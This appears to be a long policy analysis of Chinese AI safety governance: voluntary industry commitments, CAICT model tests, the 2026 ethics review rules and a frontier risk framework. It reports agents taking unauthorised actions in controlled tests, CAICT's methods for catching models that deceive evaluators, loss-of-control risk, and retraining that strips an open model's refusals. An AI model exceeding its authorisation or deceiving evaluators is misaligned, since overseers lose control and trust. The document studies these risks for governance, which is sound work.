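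Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show companies that it welcomed AI. The drafters knew about thresholds. Concordia AI reported that when CAICT followed up with the signatories in early 2025, it encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies link precautions to what a model can do. Although CAICT has not asked companies to commit to thresholds, its *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, advises developers to decide what level of frontier risk they will accept. It gives as an example OpenAI's rule that only models rated at medium risk or below may be deployed.

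The AIIA's text is stronger in some other respects. It has more detail on protecting data and infrastructure. It also has a line on open-source safety, which matters for companies that publish so many of their models, but the line does not specify what the safety measures should be.

The stronger wording of the Seoul commitments has not produced much compliance in China. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit, and three Chinese companies had signed by early 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found compliance patchy worldwide and said that none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised. CAICT counted only 20 signatories from all countries in September 2025, four more than at the start, although Singer had hoped that many more Chinese companies would sign in Paris that February.

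### What the companies disclosed

CAICT gave the signatories until 15 March 2025 to describe how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in evaluations. In July it opened a website with the results. By CAICT's count, 18 companies responded and there are 43 typical practices on the site, covering subjects such as team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

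There were 22 signatories by then, so at least four had not responded. CAICT's report gives the number of companies that responded but doesn't name them, though DeepSeek was apparently one. If each of the 18 companies had described one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries. There were 43, so even on a generous reading, a lot is missing.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described the entries as brief, "relatively generic" summaries of common practices, with little detail about individual companies. That makes them hard to check. If a company says that it has a red team, an outsider cannot tell whether three people tested a model for an afternoon or thirty tested it for a month. A useful disclosure would name the model, the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded. If the model is open, another laboratory could then download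 it and repeat the test.

CAICT's own report also shows why having a safety team proves little. CAICT found that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate the engineers, lawyers and researchers elsewhere. Such a company could truthfully report a team, a leader and an organisation chart even if the people training its next model ignored them. Some caution about the report is also sensible because CAICT thanks several signatories, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, for helping with it.

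The report presents verification as a future task. CAICT writes that the industry could use the commitments, supervised trials and cooperation with third parties to promote tests, partly to check that companies' disclosures are true. This is a fairly clear admission that nobody had systematically checked the July disclosures by January 2026.

American companies have since promised independent outside review, which the Chinese companies have not. CNR reported that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia were among the signatories of an accord on frontier AI at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to run them, independent outside reviewers, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems the reviewers find. Like the AIIA's commitments, it is voluntary and carries no government penalties. But unlike readers of the AIIA's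 website, an outside reviewer with access to a company could discover that its safety team had no power over releases.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua University scholar Dong (2026) cited the British AI Security Institute's report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The tests caused no known harm, and they revealed behaviour that a written commitment could not have revealed.

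### The Commitments Framework of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, Yu and representatives of other institutions presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at a session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The China AI Safety and Development Association hosted the session. CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) gives the framework in Chinese and English. It has seven commitments, and the first five are essentially unchanged from the earlier text.

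The sixth commitment used to be about research and now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields". Companies should assess how people might abuse AI in those fields and prevent abuse in high-risk situations. The text does not specify the fields or situations. Obvious examples would be the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Yu warned at the same session advanced AI could help with.

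The revision also dropped the 2024 text's mention of "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which was the closest that text came to loss of control. The new sixth commitment doesn't refer to agents or robots, and its specific instructions concern only abuse by people. A company could still read loss of control into "safety and security risks in frontier fields", but the AIIA's revised text addresses it less explicitly than the original, even though it is more explicit about misuse. Meanwhile, TC260 was becoming more explicit about loss of control in its governance framework.

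The new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, says companies are to take part in global dialogues and share their experience of identifying, assessing and preventing risks. They also promise public education and training in AI skills. A company could meet much of this commitment by having an employee give a talk at a conference abroad. The commitment does not mention sharing test results, reporting incidents to other countries or letting foreign researchers examine a model.

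CAICT evidently wrote the document partly for foreign readers. The Chinese preamble describes keeping such promises as essential to winning the trust of society, but the English version has "the trust of the international community".

### Did companies refuse to sign it?

AI Frontiers observed that DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent from this second round of commitments. If companies that signed in 2024 were unwilling to sign a text that said slightly more about frontier risk, that would suggest they had been willing to promise good data security but not to prevent catastrophes.

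On the other reading, the second text was a plan for further work by the AIIA, so companies had not yet been asked to sign anything. DeepSeek and others had only just reported on the first set of commitments.

The documents mostly support this second reading. The preamble says that the members of the association that hosted the session are launching the framework. The association's founding members were universities, laboratories and research institutes, with no AI companies. The text has no list of signatories. CAICT announced that it would put the framework into practice by working with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing, which must mean the companies that had signed in 2024. In January 2026, CAICT still recorded the 22 signatures under the 2024 text and mentioned none under the new one.

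DeepSeek's absence is therefore poor evidence that it rejected the framework. Still, the framework does not read much like a work plan, since it has no tasks, dates or responsible departments and is mostly written as company promises. AI Frontiers was also right about the practical result. The 22 companies have promised to study frontier applications, but no public record shows them promising to prevent frontier risks or to cooperate internationally. Foreign officials who quote the sixth and seventh commitments to a Chinese developer may be holding it to commitments it never signed.

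The confusion has affected how people abroad describe the commitments. China Daily noted that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries, mentioned the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies, which was the number of companies with commitments in December 2024.

### More pledges, few checks

If the framework was a work plan, results should have begun to appear by late 2026. There is little public sign of a second round of company disclosures or of tests tied to the first round. Most of what followed has been new pledges on narrower subjects.

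Before OpenClaw became popular, the AIIA led commitments on agent safety that thirteen Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At an industry conference in July 2026, another group published a pledge on how agents handle personal information. Its first 31 signatories included Tencent, Baidu and the delivery company Meituan, according to 新浪网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026). The Wuzhen pact on agents followed in November.

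New pledges are easy for everyone involved. A company that has signed four looks more responsible than one that has signed a single pledge, even if nobody has checked its compliance with any of them. Pledges have some use when a technology changes quickly, because companies can name a danger in them long before a standard is ready. The agent pledges came at least a year before the expected completion of TC260's mandatory standard. But a developer that wanted to show it was serious would do more good by publishing the results of one difficult test than by signing another pledge.

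The AIIA's most practical work in 2026 focused on cloud providers. Many people installed OpenClaw through these companies' packages, so a few providers could protect many users by changing the default settings. Concordia AI reported that the alliance was collecting good practices from providers and running security tests, while TC260 worked on instructions for people who deploy agents.

### CAICT's model tests

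CAICT also tests models itself, and the results are more informative than the disclosures. Its main general test is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it started through the AIIA with more than 30 organisations. According to CAICT's January report, the benchmark has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including hidden instructions and misleading prompts. The original version covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics.

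Version 2.0, which the AIIA presented at its February 2026 plenary, has five categories: content, protection, applications, settings and frontier risks. The frontier risks category is new, and its scope is unclear from the name alone. In a November 2025 report, CAICT divided frontier risks into models that resist alignment and models that develop self-awareness. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, given Yu's warning a few months earlier.

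CAICT published the results of its tests on 15 open-source coding models at the same time. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all of which had signed the 2024 commitments. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. It measured three kinds of task:

- When testers described what they wanted in ordinary language, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. In 9.5 per cent of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes.
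- When testers gave a model existing code and asked for a malicious version, it resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.
- When a model had to explain code, it also made errors, but CAICT thought that the potential for misuse was lower.

The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used more advanced attacks on their safeguards. If about one attempt in three succeeds, a person who makes three independent attempts to get attack code has about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

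These figures show that signing the commitments did not make the models safe. The companies may still have complied, because the second commitment requires testing but sets no minimum score. A company could run the same tests as CAICT, get the same poor scores and release the model without breaking that commitment.

CAICT's tests have limits too. The institute acknowledged in its November report that Chinese benchmarks mainly test whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign ones give more coverage to frontier risks and malicious intentions. In January it wrote that the industry had no agreed benchmark and that results from different institutions were hard to compare. CAICT also runs the secretariat of the alliance that many of these companies belong to, so it has a reason not to embarrass them, though it is somewhat reassuring that it published such bad results.

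The January report includes a section on testing models that deceive their evaluators. Testers can make it hard for a model to tell whether it is being trained, evaluated or used. They can also give it a chance to misbehave during an apparently routine task, or monitor its written reasoning as well as its answers. CAICT takes its examples of these methods from foreign groups, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception. CAICT describes this area as exploratory, and a foreign laboratory could offer something here that CAICT has already said it wants.

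In July 2025, CAICT announced an open-source model safety initiative with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). This is closer contact with foreign organisations than a comment on a TC260 draft would bring, although none of the 22 signatories of the AIIA's commitments is a foreign company.

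### MIIT's own committee and benchmark

MIIT's AI standards committee began work in December 2024, the same month as the commitments. MIIT's *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, the plan for setting it up, put the secretariat at CAICT and made CAICT responsible for funding and working conditions. The plan called for members from companies, research institutes, universities, associations and testing bodies. It did not specifically provide for foreign members, though it listed cooperation with international standards organisations among the committee's tasks.

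Safety is one of the committee's five areas of work. It released a draft guide to future safety standards in March 2025 and the final version in July. The draft covered interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its output), risk classification and the safety of agents, with many standards due within two or three years. Concordia AI thought the short timetable showed a serious intention to carry out the plan.

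CAICT is leading an industry standard that covers much of the same material as the first of the AIIA's commitments. It sets requirements for how a company organises and runs risk management and controls risks throughout an AI system's life. If the committee finishes it, an assessor could ask for documents and interview staff instead of relying on a brief statement on a website.

In July 2026 a second institute, the MIIT-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, announced that it was building a safety benchmark for generative AI. It sought help from companies and experts, but the notice appeared on a Monday and applications were due on Tuesday, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Foreign experts would have had almost no chance to hear about it in time.

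The planned benchmark covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and is meant to combine automated attacks with human supervision. The centre justified the project by saying that existing frameworks did not meet the complex needs of safety governance and that companies needed a standard platform to help with compliance. Its criticism of existing frameworks was odd because CAICT, which is also an MIIT institute, had presented version 2.0 of its own benchmark five months earlier. The two institutes may be competing for the same work.

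### Whether MIIT's side competes with TC260

The plans of MIIT's committee and TC260 overlap a great deal. Both include standards on agents and on classifying risks, and TC260 published its own draft map of 24 current and future safety standards two months before MIIT's draft guide. Both sides have a reason to hurry, because industry standards may only fill gaps left by national ones, so TC260 can keep MIIT out of a subject by finishing first.

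But they do not seem to have very different aims. The July 2026 benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's standard for generative AI services. It is very probably being built to test models against TC260's catalogue. Neither the six dimensions Chen lists nor TC260's 31 risks include weapons or loss of control. The same organisations also appear on both sides. CESI, an MIIT institute, leads the drafting of TC260's main AI standards, and Alibaba, Huawei and Ant have signed the AIIA's commitments and helped to write TC260's documents.

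A company that had to choose between TC260 and CAICT would follow TC260, because the CAC uses TC260's requirements in filing and a poor result can delay a launch. A bad score from CAICT is embarrassing at most. MIIT's institutes probably compete more with each other for testing work than with TC260 for authority.

A foreign laboratory with a new safety test may still find it easier to start with CAICT. A benchmark does not need the SAC's approval or a 60-day comment period, and CAICT could try a shutdown test on a few open Chinese models within weeks. If the results were consistent, CESI or a company that belongs to both groups could propose the test to TC260. TC260 would bring the test to many more developers, including those that have never signed a pledge.

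## Learned societies, ethics codes and the 2026 ethics review rules

China's learned societies cannot bar people from building AI, whereas in many countries a doctor who breaks the medical profession's code can lose the right to practise. A developer can train a model without belonging to the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence or the China Computer Federation, so expulsion, presumably the heaviest penalty either could impose, would not stop someone from working. Neither society appears to have an AI safety code that binds its members, and there seems to be no public record of either disciplining anyone over AI ethics.

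Their parent body, the China Association for Science and Technology, does not seem to have a disciplinary record on AI either, but its official status gives it more influence. It was one of the ten bodies that issued China's general rules on ethics review in science, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). It also co-issued the AI version in 2026.

The 2026 rules allow learned societies to write their own norms and guidelines for ethics review in their fields, and the government encourages them to help draft and try out standards. The computer federation could, for example, publish a guide to reviewing experiments that give AI agents internet access. The guide would be voluntary, like a group standard, but a company's reviewers might well use it if they had no better guidance.

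### From principles to procedure

Chinese scientists began with general statements. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry group. These organizations asked researchers to control risks and encouraged continued study of the dangers of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. A month later, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles, including safety and controllability. Neither document included a procedure for checking compliance.

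The same expert committee issued a set of ethical norms on 25 September 2021, detailing its 2019 principles. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) lists the norms' six basic requirements: promote human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Another 18 requirements apply to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. On controllability, the committee wrote that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. In 2021, developers did not have to show anyone that their systems could be stopped. Chinese leaders were using much the same words about human control in 2026.

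The review procedure came from medicine, where hospital ethics committees have long examined the plan for a trial before the first patient takes part. The general rules of 2023, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, extended this kind of review to science and technology more widely. They cover research on people and animals, and other work that could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive fields.

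MIIT and nine other bodies adapted these rules to AI in *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), dated 20 March and published in early April. Five of the six topics that reviewers must examine correspond to requirements in the 2021 norms, and the sixth, transparency, replaces ethical literacy. A committee must now assess specific projects on these topics and reach a decision by a deadline.

Between 2023 and 2026, the CAC, the central bank and the state's economic planning agency joined the list of issuers, and the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, left it. MIIT is in charge of AI ethics, and the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences.

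### Who needs a committee

The measures require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that work on AI to set up ethics committees. An earlier draft asked for this only "where conditions permit", and AI Safety in China pointed out that the final version drops those words.

The duty is not quite universal, because the article that creates it refers back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only in organisations working in ethically sensitive fields. An organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, can send its projects to an outside service centre, as a ten-person software company probably will.

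A committee must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation must give it staff, an office and money, and protect its independence. Independence will be hard to protect in a company, where most members may be colleagues of the person whose project they are judging and the chair may report to an executive who has already promised the product to customers. The 2023 rules, which also govern the make-up of AI committees, should help because they require some members from outside the organisation. A company could also publish the reasons for refusals, but the AI measures do not require this.

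### What the reviewers do

The person in charge of a project submits a plan, an assessment of the ethical risks with measures to control them, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The plan must explain the algorithm, the source of the data, the testing method, the funding, and the expected uses and users. The reviewers then choose a procedure.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
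|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life; small changes to an approved plan; follow-up reviews without major changes | At least two committee members | 30 days |
| General | Other projects | At least five members from different fields | 30 days, longer in complicated cases |
| Emergency | Urgent situations, such as a public emergency | According to the committee's own emergency rules | Normally 72 hours, or 36 hours if expert review follows |
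| Expert review | Three high-risk categories, after the first review | An expert group that a ministry or province organises | A further 30 days |

If the two reviewers in a simplified procedure disagree, or either has doubts, the project moves to the general procedure. Outside specialists can advise a full committee but cannot vote.

The reviewers concentrate on the six topics. For well-being, they weigh the project's benefits against its risks. For fairness, they look at the training data and whether the design could lead to discrimination or "algorithmic exploitation", which would cover delivery software that sets drivers impossible schedules. For controllability, they check how the system behaves in unusual conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether there is an emergency plan. The other three topics are transparency, privacy, and records that allow an investigator to trace responsibility.

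These questions are sensible, but the ethics measures set no pass rates for them, unlike the generative AI standard, which limits how many bad answers a system can give. Two competent committees applying the measures could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions about whether its risks were reasonable.

The committee can approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes. The unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) gives the last option as "approval after modification". The Chinese wording means the applicant revises the plan and the committee then reviews it again. A foreign company that relied on the English version might start work before the second review.

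An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal to the committee or service centre that made it. If the grounds are good enough, the same reviewers have seven working days to decide again. The measures do not provide for an appeal to anyone else.

After approving a project, the reviewers normally look at it again within 12 months, or within six if it is high-risk, and they can suspend or end it. The person in charge must also tell them if the risks change.

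### A high-risk project from application to decision

High-risk projects need a second review by experts from outside the organisation. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, MIIT's science and technology department (2026) lists three categories:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect human behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide what society thinks
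- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

A hypothetical private company in Hangzhou wants to build software for an ambulance service. The software would decide, without a human dispatcher, which emergency calls get an ambulance first. This software belongs in the third category.

The project manager submits the plan, and the company's ethics committee accepts the application on 1 September. Five members meet, including an engineer, an emergency doctor, an ethicist and a lawyer. They find that most of the training records come from the city centre, so the software may give too little priority to calls from villages. They also notice that dispatchers can see its decisions but cannot reverse them. On 25 September they ask for changes. The company adds rural records and an override button, resubmits the plan on 20 October and passes the first review on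 10 November.

The company then applies to the provincial authority for expert review. A company belonging to the central government would apply to the responsible ministry instead. The province appoints a group of experts, who have 30 days from receiving the application to check whether the committee followed the rules and reached a reasonable opinion. If they reply on 10 December, the committee can make its final decision that day, 100 days after it accepted the original application. The next review is due within about six months. If the risks change significantly before then, the company must repeat both reviews.

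The experts in this example have judged the committee's opinion and may never have tested the software. The software may not exist yet, since the review is supposed to come before the work. Ethics review is therefore useful for questioning a company's plans, but it is a poor substitute for testing what the company has built.

The measures also leave the final decision with the company's committee, which must base it on the experts' opinion. They don't specify what happens if the committee disagrees with them, but few companies would start a high-risk project after a group appointed by the province had objected to it.

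### The service centres

Provinces and ministries can set up service centres that review projects for other organisations. The authorities can also ask a centre to carry out the second, expert review. AI Safety in China reported that the final version added a conflict-of-interest rule that bars a centre from doing both reviews for the same project. In the ambulance example, a company that had used a service centre for the first review would need a different centre, or an expert group, for the second.

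This rule prevents a centre from checking its own work, but centres may also sell training and advice, and the rule does not stop a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing it. A centre that earns fees this way has a reason to review its clients leniently. The authorities could address this conflict of interest by assigning companies to centres instead of letting companies choose.

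The 2026 rules set no separate penalties. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) explains that the authorities must punish violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If a company skipped the review and then leaked patients' records, the authorities could probably find a suitable penalty under these laws. It is less clear how they would treat a company whose ethics committee met on time but approved every project.

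### Supporting standards and city trials

Much will depend on standards that do not exist yet. CAICT and CESI have announced plans for standards on committees, service centres, review procedures, reviewers' skills and ethical risk assessment. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT was also considering setting up a service centre, so it could end up writing the rules for service centres while running one.

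MIIT launched trials of the system in selected cities on 9 May 2026, and officials discussed them at a press conference that August. The trials were to take place in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) reports that each province could nominate one or two cities and had until 20 May to submit its plans, with the trials running from 1 June to 30 November.

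The cities were to help set up committees and service centres, review real projects and collect cases in a database. The whole programme was meant to produce more than five standards. Reviewers could start with existing guidelines on assessing the ethical risks of AI and on the ethics of generative AI. Each province had to carry out at least three expert reviews, or one every two months. That many reviews is enough to test whether the forms make sense, but too few to test whether different experts reach consistent decisions.

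MIIT promised recognition, favourable policies and funding to regions that did well. It monitored progress every month and counted the reviews. Local officials therefore had good reason to complete many reviews, but less reason to issue a refusal that would delay an important local company.

In August, vice minister Xin Guobin said only that multiple cities were taking part, Xinhua reported. The ministry does not seem to have published their names, and no results were public by early December.

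### What is known about the reviews

No committee appears to have published a complete review of an AI project under the 2026 measures. Organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and submit annual reports. The ministries share this information among themselves, but the AI measures do not require anyone to publish it. The 2023 rules, in the English version on CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* page, require reviewers to make the system and its procedures public, but not their decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how many projects the committees refuse.

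Some ethics reviews may come to use AI tools. In July 2026, an institute that the China Association for Science and Technology runs with Fudan University launched the second version of Mirror, an AI agent for ethics review, according to Fudan's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026). Such a tool could help a small company notice that its application lacks an emergency plan. It could also help companies write applications that satisfy reviewers without changing their projects, particularly if the reviewers use the same tool.

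In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report for the same conference, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at the same institute warned that tools for managing ethics throughout a system's life easily turn into "paper compliance", with assessment reports, audit records and checklists. It seems this could happen here too, since a committee with 30 days and a pile of documents will tend to check the documents.

None of the measures' 37 articles requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the CAC. Geopolitechs' commentary describes this as a requirement, and it may exist in the CAC's own practice.

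### What foreign experts can do

The measures apply to AI research and development in China, with no exception for foreign-owned laboratories. A foreign company with a research centre in Shanghai would probably need to set up an ethics committee or use a service centre. SESEC thinks ethics compliance is an increasingly important condition for bringing higher-risk AI to the Chinese market, and that standards and third-party services may give Europeans a way to take part.

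A foreign specialist could also advise a committee, since the rules on outside advisers exclude only people with a direct interest in the project. The practical obstacle is confidentiality. The application includes the algorithm and data sources, and the 2023 rules require special care with trade secrets, state secrets and sensitive matters. Many companies would rather not send such an application abroad.

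Joint research is a more promising route, because organisations that work together on a project may recognise each other's reviews. A British and a Chinese university studying how to keep AI agents under control could ask to use this provision, although it does not mention foreign institutions. Even if the Chinese side insisted on its own review, the two committees could compare their reasons, and each would learn how the other thinks about risk.

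Chinese and foreign experts already exchange some ideas. The advisers to Yang and colleagues included Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester and Fan Kefeng of CESI, one of the institutes planning the supporting standards. The Chinese government also wants an international audience for its approach. In August, MIIT said that many countries had responded positively to a recent Chinese action plan on international AI ethics governance, but Beijing News' *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) names none of them.

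Foreigners can expect "ethics" to have some political content here. In its introduction to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, an English translation of the 2025 draft, CSET describes one purpose of the committees as confirming that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The final version still lists public order among the things a project may put at risk, and its second high-risk category concerns influence over public opinion. A foreign reviewer could help with a question about patient safety but reasonably decline one about social mobilisation.

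### Whether the rules cover frontier model training

Training a frontier model probably falls within the general scope of the measures, which cover research and development that may create ethical risks to life, health or public order. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon clearly creates such risks. But the measures set no threshold for computing power and have no category for frontier models. The developer must recognise the risk and apply for review. If a laboratory decides that its next language model raises no ethical problems, its ethics committee may never see the plan.

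Expert review is less certain. The second high-risk category seems to fit most large language models, since a system that can write persuasive messages to millions of people can influence public opinion. However, article 26 lets a project skip expert review if it already has to go through registration, filing or administrative approval and that process covers ethics. The article's examples include generative AI services. MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

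However, filing comes only before a public launch, after training. If a developer skips expert review because it will file later, its own committee still has to approve the project, but no government-appointed experts would examine the plan before training began.

On a literal reading, a model for internal use could face more outside review than a public chatbot, because it does not need filing and so the exemption should not apply. The laboratory could argue, though, that a model nobody outside it can use has no power to mobilise the public. The third category does not clearly apply either, because it covers autonomous systems for particular dangerous settings, and a general-purpose model is not for any particular setting.

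A committee that did review a training plan would face a more basic problem, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. The committee could still attach conditions, such as requiring the laboratory to pause at set points, test whether the model gives useful help with pathogens or cyberattacks, and continue only if the results stay below an agreed limit. It would not need new powers to do this, since the measures already call for monitoring and emergency plans and allow a committee to stop a project. But waiting up to 12 months for a follow-up review would be far too slow, because a developer may train several models in that time.

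MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology could fairly easily require expert review of frontier training, because they can change the list of high-risk activities without rewriting the measures. The expert reviews in the city trials are meant to help them decide what to change. They could add training runs above a certain size to the list, or models that show dangerous abilities in early tests. They would also have to exclude these projects from the article 26 exemption, or most developers could continue to rely on filing.

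Some people in MIIT's system already treat loss of control as an ethical question. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT institute, lists it as one of five kinds of AI ethics risk, along with infringement of rights, discrimination, harm to society and unclear responsibility. Yang and colleagues argue that laws, institutions and engineering will not be enough to deal with superintelligence. They propose an "ethicist AI" that would watch for conflicts between people and AI systems and leave the disputed decisions to people. The proposal is still mostly philosophical, and a regulator would first have to establish whether such a system would reliably report conflicts. A rule requiring outside experts to review the largest training runs would be much simpler to introduce.

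## The frontier risk framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework offers a method for deciding which test results should make a laboratory stop a training run. An ethics committee would have to decide this if it wanted to attach conditions to a run. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the framework in July 2025 as a guide to severe risks for developers of general-purpose models, and version 2.0 followed in July 2026.

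Of all the Chinese documents on AI safety, this framework is closest to the frontier safety policies of Western developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that companies use these policies to set out when they will test a model and what would make them halt its development or deployment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most company policies cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, and several developers added manipulation and self-replication in 2025. The Chinese framework has covered nearly all of these subjects since its first version.

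A company policy is a company's promise about its own models. The framework differs mainly in that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI use it to recommend what other organisations should do, and they cannot force any developer to comply.

### A state-backed laboratory and a private partner

AI Frontiers describes Shanghai AI Lab as state-backed. The lab is close to both regulators and standards committees, though it is neither, and WG9 held its July 2026 plenary there. A year earlier, according to Concordia AI, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission singled out the lab's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking.

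Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed this law in 2024. Developers should improve a model's safety as fast as its capability, which would follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. The law is little help by itself because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. Zhou also suggested yellow and red lines, which testers can use more easily.

Concordia AI has no official status, though it has a seat in WG9. It calls the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose models. That may be right, but Concordia co-wrote the framework. Shanghai AI Lab writes the guidance and tests other developers' models, but it also trains its own, including SafeWork-R1, so it competes with some of those developers, at least in research.

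### Lines and zones

The laboratory's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides the risks into four domains according to where the threat comes from:

- Misuse starts with malicious people outside the developer.
- Loss of control starts with a model's own tendency to undermine control. It includes a gradual decline in human oversight as well as active resistance.
- Accidents start with a mistake by an operator or a model in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others.
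- Systemic risks come from a poor fit between the technology and a society's institutions.

A red line is an outcome that a developer must not allow. A yellow line is an early warning, usually a test result suggesting that a model is approaching a red line. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, which all belong to the first two domains. The framework also describes the kind of accidents a power company might worry about, but apparently sets no line for them.

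The framework has six stages. A developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the result by placing the model in a zone, takes measures to lower risk, and governs the whole process through bodies such as a risk committee. The zone determines what happens to the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), adapted the method to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

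| Zone | General treatment | Treatment of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights, if the risk from modified copies is also acceptable |
| Yellow | Require stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers or approved users, or offer the model online while assessing whether to publish it |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and evaluate again; if the weights are already public, rely on hosting platforms and others to limit the harm |

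Under the framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a model can reach the red zone before it has any customers. TC260's framework grades a system partly by how many people use it, so a dangerous model inside a laboratory could get a moderate grade.

### A biology test from start to finish

Suppose that a company has trained a model and plans to publish the weights. It begins by describing a threat, for instance a person with some laboratory training who tries to grow a dangerous virus and gets stuck when an experiment fails. The red line might be a model that gives this person enough help to succeed. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the yellow line has to be something measurable, such as finding faults in laboratory protocols as well as a specialist does. (The lines and figures in this example are invented.)

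In the test, specialists find 40 of 100 planted faults and the model finds 46, so it has crossed the yellow line. The model also refuses 97 per cent of openly dangerous requests, which would be fairly reassuring if the company offered it only through its own website. There, the company could check users' identities, filter questions and answers, and control how customers deployed the model. Tse and colleagues point out that all three measures depend on control over access, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

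The testers therefore retrain the model on a few harmful examples, as an attacker would. Its refusal rate falls to 8 per cent, while its skill at finding faults stays the same. The company has to judge the model by this retrained version. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few examples undid a model's safety training, and an attacker could even get the model to write them. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have not proved much more durable. In one case, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back.

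The next step is to compare the model with what people can already get. The new release adds little danger if another downloadable model finds 45 of the faults, but a lot if the best alternative finds 20. In the second case, the company should restrict access or start again. It could train a new model on data without the hazardous biology, which appears to be one of the most durable defences. Such models resist harmful retraining far better and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. They can still use dangerous information in a document they are given, so the company would also need other precautions.

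This comparison can mislead if developers always compare against the latest rival. If five releases in a row are each 10 per cent more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the fifth is 61 per cent more helpful than the model they started from, though no single step looked serious. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the trend periodically, but they also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed-source frontier. As the frontier advances, those lighter checks will come to cover models that would have caused alarm two years earlier, so a fixed threshold would be safer for weapons risks.

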